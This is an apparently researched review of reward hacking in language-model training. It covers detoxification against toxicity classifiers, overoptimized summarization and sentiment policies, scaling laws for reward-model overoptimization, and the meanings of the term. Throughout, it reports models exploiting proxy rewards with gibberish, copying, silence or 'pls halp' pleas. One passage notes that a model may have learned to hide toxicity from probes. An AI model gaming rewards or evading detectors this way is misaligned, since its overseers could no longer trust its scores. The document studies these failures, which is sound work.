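| GPT-2 | none | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | Perspective | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| PPO | Kaggle classifier | 0.288 | 0.130 | 18.22 |
| Quark | Perspective | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| Quark | Kaggle classifier | 0.237 | 0.118 | 17.23 |
| TOLE | Kaggle classifier | 0.206 | 0.105 | 15.45 |

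Li and colleagues don't report the Kaggle classifier's scores for the trained models, so the share of the improvement that remained after the change of classifier can't be calculated directly. The reductions in the table allow an indirect comparison. With the Kaggle reward, PPO achieved 77% of the reduction in expected maximum toxicity that it achieved with the Perspective reward, and Quark achieved 88%. For toxicity probability, the figures are 82% and 83%.

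By this estimate, most of the improvement doesn't depend on training and testing with the same classifier. But if continuations are independent, about 0.50% of Quark's were still toxic after training with the Kaggle reward, compared with 0.14% with the Perspective reward. The lower rate with Perspective could mean that Lu and colleagues' model had adapted to Perspective's quirks, but Perspective may also have been the better classifier, or the two teams may have trained differently.

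The size of TOLE's improvement over GPT-2 is also uncertain. The GPT-2 row matches the 2021 figures exactly, so Li and colleagues probably copied it. If their version of Perspective would have given GPT-2 about 0.37, TOLE lowered expected maximum toxicity by 45%, not 61%.

Human ratings can't settle this. Five students rated how polite, respectful and reasonable the texts were on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave TOLE 8.2, Quark 7.9 and GeDi 7.5. They did not rate GPT-2, so their scores don't show how much any method improved on the original model. They also gave GeDi only 5.1 for fluency, compared with 7.0 for both Quark and TOLE, which supports the view that GeDi's high perplexity reflected worse writing.

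Li and colleagues suspected that a model could learn to exploit its classifier, so they sorted the rewards into a few intervals and added random noise within each one. The model could then learn which texts were clearly better, but not the finer differences in the classifier's scores. When they left this step out of an experiment on sentiment, both variety and accuracy, as measured by a separate classifier, declined. Training on the raw score had apparently taught the model something that the second classifier did not recognize as the requested sentiment.

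### How separate the second classifier is

Jigsaw ran the Kaggle competition, so Perspective may share errors with a classifier trained on the competition's data, and also with DeepMind's BERT filter. Such overlap is common. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists the training data of several open toxicity classifiers, four of which were trained on Jigsaw's datasets.

Several recent papers avoid the overlap but test with a doubtful classifier. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) and *RL-IF* (2026) both trained language models against Facebook's RoBERTa classifier and tested them with the apparently Danish classifier from Hugging Face's script. *RL-IF* chose a separate classifier to guard against reward hacking, but a classifier built for Danish gives little protection when the texts are in English.

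*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used the same pair and added two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data. The researchers trained GPT-Neo 2.7B with PPO on toxic prompts, and all four classifiers scored continuations of the same 500 prompts, averaged over five training runs. After standard PPO, average toxicity was 0.20% according to RoBERTa (which had supplied the reward), 6.98% according to the Danish classifier, and 0.85% according to toxic-bert (one of the English ones).

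Each classifier has its own scale, so the gap between 0.20% and 6.98% isn't evidence of exploitation. The relevant comparison is how much each score changed from the untrained model's, which the paper shows only in a chart.

Comparing training methods is more informative. The paper's own method drops any sampled text whose effect on the model's weights would tend to lower the expected reward on other prompts. RoBERTa's score was 0.20% after standard PPO and 0.02% after one version of this method. The Danish classifier's score also fell to about a tenth of its PPO level, to 0.68%, and the English classifiers' scores fell at least as steeply. If the extra reward had come from errors peculiar to RoBERTa, the other classifiers' scores should not have fallen so closely in line with its own.

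The classifiers would also agree if the model had stopped producing anything of substance. The experiment tracked reward and toxicity but not fluency or variety, and its KL penalty was loose. The program adjusted the penalty to target a divergence of 70 nats for continuations of up to 30 tokens, or at least 2.3 nats per token. At that level, a typical token is about ten times as probable under the trained model as under the original, compared with about 2.5 times in Faal and colleagues' setup.

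*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two sources of feedback. The language model Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier picked the least and most toxic of the five. Training then made the least toxic replies more likely relative to the most toxic ones. The share of toxic replies to 100 new prompts fell from 23% to 11%, but the classifier that measured this drop had also picked the training replies.

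They then chose the replies with a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal state instead of its text. After this training, the text classifier still found fewer toxic replies, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. Most of the improvement therefore appeared even when the text classifier had not chosen the replies. But the probes had learned from the text classifier's labels, so they may have inherited its errors. The difference between 11% and 15% is also less than one standard error, and each result comes from a single training run.

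After training with the text classifier, new probes that had not been used in training were worse at separating the replies the classifier labelled toxic from the rest. Their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random non-toxic one, was 0.77 after training with the text classifier and 0.93 after training with one probe. This may be a warning sign that the model learned to express toxicity in a less detectable way. A simpler possibility is that the few replies still labelled toxic included more false alarms, as in DeepMind's study, and that the probes were correct where they differed from the classifier.

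*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) studied automated safety testing rather than detoxification. It found a model exploiting the reward from a RoBERTa toxicity classifier in ways that a second classifier revealed.

Language models can also rescore outputs, but published comparisons are rare here too. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes an entry in a contest to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The system wrote three versions of each sentence and submitted the one that scored highest on the contest's automatic metric, which combines a toxicity classifier with measures of meaning and fluency. The entry ranked first on that metric and third when a language model judged the contest. Selecting outputs by the metric may have inflated the first ranking, but the language model could also have weighed meaning and politeness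 differently.

### What the closure of Perspective prevents

Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access to Perspective in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Once the service ends on December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to use Perspective to train or evaluate new models. Researchers already couldn't repeat the early experiments exactly, because users could never call an older version.

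Researchers can still score saved outputs with other classifiers. If a study kept each text's Perspective score, they can use those scores in place of the old classifier when testing whether a model exploited it. They can also generate new text with Lu and colleagues' published models for people and other classifiers to judge.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to measure how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on these texts, but it can't supply Perspective scores for anything a model writes later. It also contains identifiers instead of the texts, and some of the originals may no longer be available.

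The obvious replacements have familiar weaknesses. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model while keeping the same name, so scores could drift again. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and a fixed, reported version.

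Newer language models are not clearly better at recognizing toxicity either. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that smaller classifiers trained on its dataset recognized toxicity slightly better than large language models, and that Perspective's accuracy was no better than chance. The smaller classifiers had the advantage of learning the dataset's own definition of toxicity, which was not part of Perspective's training.

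## When such failures came to be called reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" is older than the failures in detoxification. Amodei and colleagues used it in June 2016, more than three years before PPLM. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, later co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on training language models from human feedback, so the people doing that work knew the idea. Those papers report failures much like the ones in detoxification, but mostly describe them in other words. A paper from October 2022, after most of the detoxification studies, explicitly links the term to this kind of training.

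### Summaries that scored well and read badly

By 2017, researchers had seen a text generator improve an automatic score while its writing got worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarize news articles. They trained one version to imitate human summaries and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximize ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human summaries. A third version combined the two methods.

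| Training | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

Training with reinforcement learning alone produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. A later paper, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), left the model trained this way out of its comparison because its summaries were hard to read.

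Paulus and colleagues warned that it is possible to "game" such metrics without making a summary more readable or relevant, so they also tried combined training. This lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points but produced more readable text. ROUGE is a fixed formula, so this failure didn't depend on the blind spots of a neural network. The formula counts shared words and doesn't measure whether the sentences make sense.

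### Gibberish that scored 99.97% positive

The closest precedent for training against a toxicity classifier came from OpenAI in September 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted to train GPT-2 on human judgments, but first tested their method with a sentiment classifier in place of people. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive texts from negative ones. GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and the reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive.

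Without a KL penalty, the policy answered each of the published prompts with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average log-odds were about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. Ziegler and colleagues then added an entropy bonus, which made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish. Entropy can reveal that a policy has gone silent, as in the Reddit experiment, but this result suggests that rewarding entropy would not have been enough to make that policy write sensible comments.

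They give three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy's text close to the kind of text for which the reward is valid. Third, they had asked people to judge only style, so they knew the reward was incomplete and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Faal and colleagues' detoxification reward had the same gap, and their policy also began to loop when they removed the penalty.

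In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty's weight β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. For positive sentiment, the target was 10 nats over 24 tokens, which means a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable under the trained model as under the original. Faal and colleagues set a looser target, which allowed a factor of about 2.5.

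Replacing the classifier with human judgments helped. People comparing the two policies' continuations for positive sentiment preferred those from the policy trained on human judgments in 77% of cases. But human judgments were also a proxy. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively.

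Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. Ziegler and colleagues judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untrained model. The instructions also did not tell labelers to penalize copying, but that can't explain why labelers ranked the copies above human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copied text because it was quick. They wrote that the model may be "exploiting" the labelers' simple heuristics and had "degenerated to copying".

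The KL penalty can keep a policy's text fluent, but it can't correct a wrong reward, as an accident in the same project showed. A programming error reversed the reward while still holding the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. This was not reward hacking, because the policy did what the faulty program rewarded.

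### Predicted and actual preferences

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured how far a policy could optimize a learned reward before people stopped liking the results. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a neural network called the reward model learned to predict which summary they would prefer. The researchers then trained several policies with PPO against an early version of this reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

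With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With stronger optimization, the predicted preference for the summaries kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference fell behind it and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

Three of the policies trained against this reward model, with β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, diverged from the original model by 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats respectively. The published samples of overoptimized text come from a policy at 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, the longest the task allowed, a typical token is about 180 times as probable under this policy as under the original model. In one post, a man wrote that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".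 Almost all the samples end in a plea such as "pls halp".

A known weakness of the reward model may explain the pleas. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the early version, scored the summary with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time. A larger one did so only about 26% of the time. The policy had probably learned to exploit this weakness, although the researchers don't make the connection. They call the result "over-optimization" and say the policy "overfits".

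Their data also give a reason not to treat declining agreement between a classifier and human raters as proof of exploitation. The larger reward model agreed with labelers on 69.7% of summary pairs from a model trained by imitation, but on 62.3% of pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, although the second figure has a standard error of almost six points. Two summaries from a well-trained policy are probably more alike, which makes the choice harder for both labelers and the reward model. The weaker correlations in DeepMind's detoxification study could partly have the same cause.

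### How the true reward rises and then falls

Human comparisons are too expensive for mapping this pattern in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They defined this "gold standard" model's score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each of these proxies and tracked the gold score.

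They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score follows a different curve for each, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the weight of a KL penalty):

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

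reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. The formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n then gives n, the number of answers needed to reach the peak.

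| Answers per prompt | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

Choosing among more answers always raises the proxy score, but in this example the gold score peaks at 147 answers and then declines. DeepMind's detoxification study used four texts per prompt, which is far below this peak, although the real peak depends on the classifier.

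For reinforcement learning, the gold score has slope α − β − β log d and peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL figures should not be used to compare different methods.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimization. A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, as gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

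In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, as ending training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If the same holds for detoxification, Faal and colleagues' unpenalized policy may have broken down only because it moved further from GPT-2.

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these results well, but a quadratic curve in d had a similar error. The curve's exact shape is therefore less certain than its rise and fall.

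### What the detoxification studies did not measure

Gao and colleagues describe overoptimization of reward models as a special case of "specification gaming (also known as reward hacking)". They also list "GeDi-like steering" among the forms of optimization they did not test. So by late 2022, researchers at OpenAI regarded this kind of steering, one of the main detoxification methods, as another way of optimizing against a proxy.

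To draw such a curve for detoxification, researchers would need a series of models optimized to different degrees, with a toxicity score and a separate judgment of overall quality for each. The detoxification studies collected only some of this data. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of DExperts but tracked the effect with perplexity. Welbl and colleagues had people rate models at several levels of filtering, but the optimization was too weak to reach a peak in quality. Lu and colleagues never showed raters the collapsed version of Quark.

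The missing part was usually the overall human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers choose the better summary, so a blank or garbled one would lose. If raters in the Reddit experiment had chosen the better reply to each post at every setting of β, the results would probably have peaked and then fallen steeply.

Gao and colleagues' design would also have missed the silent Reddit policy if the gold standard had been only a better toxicity classifier. They acknowledge that their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people really want.

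Detoxification researchers mostly described their findings in terms of bias, measurement and trade-offs. Xu et al. blamed a spurious correlation in the training data. Welbl et al. wrote about the limits of automatic metrics, Lu et al. about biases that a policy inherits from Perspective, and Snell et al. about a trade-off between diversity and optimization. Dathathri et al. came closer to the idea of an exploited score when they warned about "fooling examples".

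Each of these descriptions suggests a different repair: better labels for a spurious correlation, human raters for an unreliable metric, and a different β for a bad trade-off. Calling all these failures reward hacking can hide those differences, but it would have drawn attention to a question the separate descriptions leave open, which is how far anyone should optimize a toxicity score at all. By 2023, DeepLearning.AI's course was using detoxification as its example of reward hacking.

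### A broad meaning and a narrow one

In its broad sense, reward hacking covers any case where optimization raises the proxy but fails to serve the goal. The 2016 account by Amodei and colleagues supports this reading, because one of the causes it lists is that designers often have to reward a partial or imperfect measure of what they want. Its examples also don't depend on the system having intentions. In one, a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

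The broad sense has a practical advantage because someone who gets a useless reply does not care whether the classifier misjudged it or ignored its uselessness. Comparing the proxy with an overall human judgment reveals both problems, which Gao and colleagues also treat as related. They expect most of the decline in their gold scores to come from unusual text that the proxy misjudges, and note that a proxy that leaves out relevant features behaves similarly.

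The difficulty is that a broad definition can turn ordinary measurement error into hacking. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the true reward by only a fraction of the apparent gain:

variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

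If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real. The score overstates the improvement, but further optimization still improves the result. Quark's toxicity scores may have overstated its advantage over DAPT for a similar reason. Calling such overstatement reward hacking would make the term apply to almost every imperfect measurement.

The narrow sense requires the policy to find an exploit, a particular way of earning reward that the designers would reject. Coding tests provide the clearest examples. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass all of them only by violating those instructions. A perfect score is therefore direct evidence of cheating. No toxicity score provides such evidence, because an honest improvement would usually lower the score too.

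People who prefer the narrow sense still have to decide how much the policy must understand. Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they thought their GPT-3-series models were not powerful enough to do this. GPT-2 was weaker still, so this standard would exclude every detoxification case. A more reasonable standard would include exploits found by trial and error, such as the "pls halp" endings. It would still exclude training filters, which never score the model's own text.

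The choice of definition also affects which remedies seem relevant. Amodei and colleagues suggest capping the reward, which removes the incentive to look for strange inputs with very high scores, but they say a cap would not stop their robot from closing its eyes. OpenAI's toxicity filter capped the reward for a Reddit comment at 0, and the policy reached that cap by writing almost nothing.

### How researchers use the term in 2026

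Current papers disagree about whether the true reward has to fall for a failure to count as reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "reward hacking" as another name for overoptimization, which it defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term when the true reward merely stops improving.

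Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write short fiction. In the standard method they tested, a language model scores each story against a fixed rubric, or list of criteria. During training, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original did not consistently improve. They present this as reward hacking.

In the final results, the rubric-trained model won 57.5% of comparisons with the original on one fiction benchmark, and its score on another rose from 77.0 to 80.3. This would not count as hacking under a definition that requires the model to end up worse than the original. But the model did lose variety, as in earlier cases. The paper reports an entropy ratio of 0.73, apparently the proportion of the original model's entropy that remained.

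Motwani and colleagues' own method changes the target during training to make it harder to exploit. The judge compares stories in pairs, and every 100 training steps the program adds a new criterion, which counts for half of the reward. This version won 73.9% of comparisons on the first benchmark and had an entropy ratio of 0.93. Detoxification researchers using Perspective had no such changing target within a single training run.
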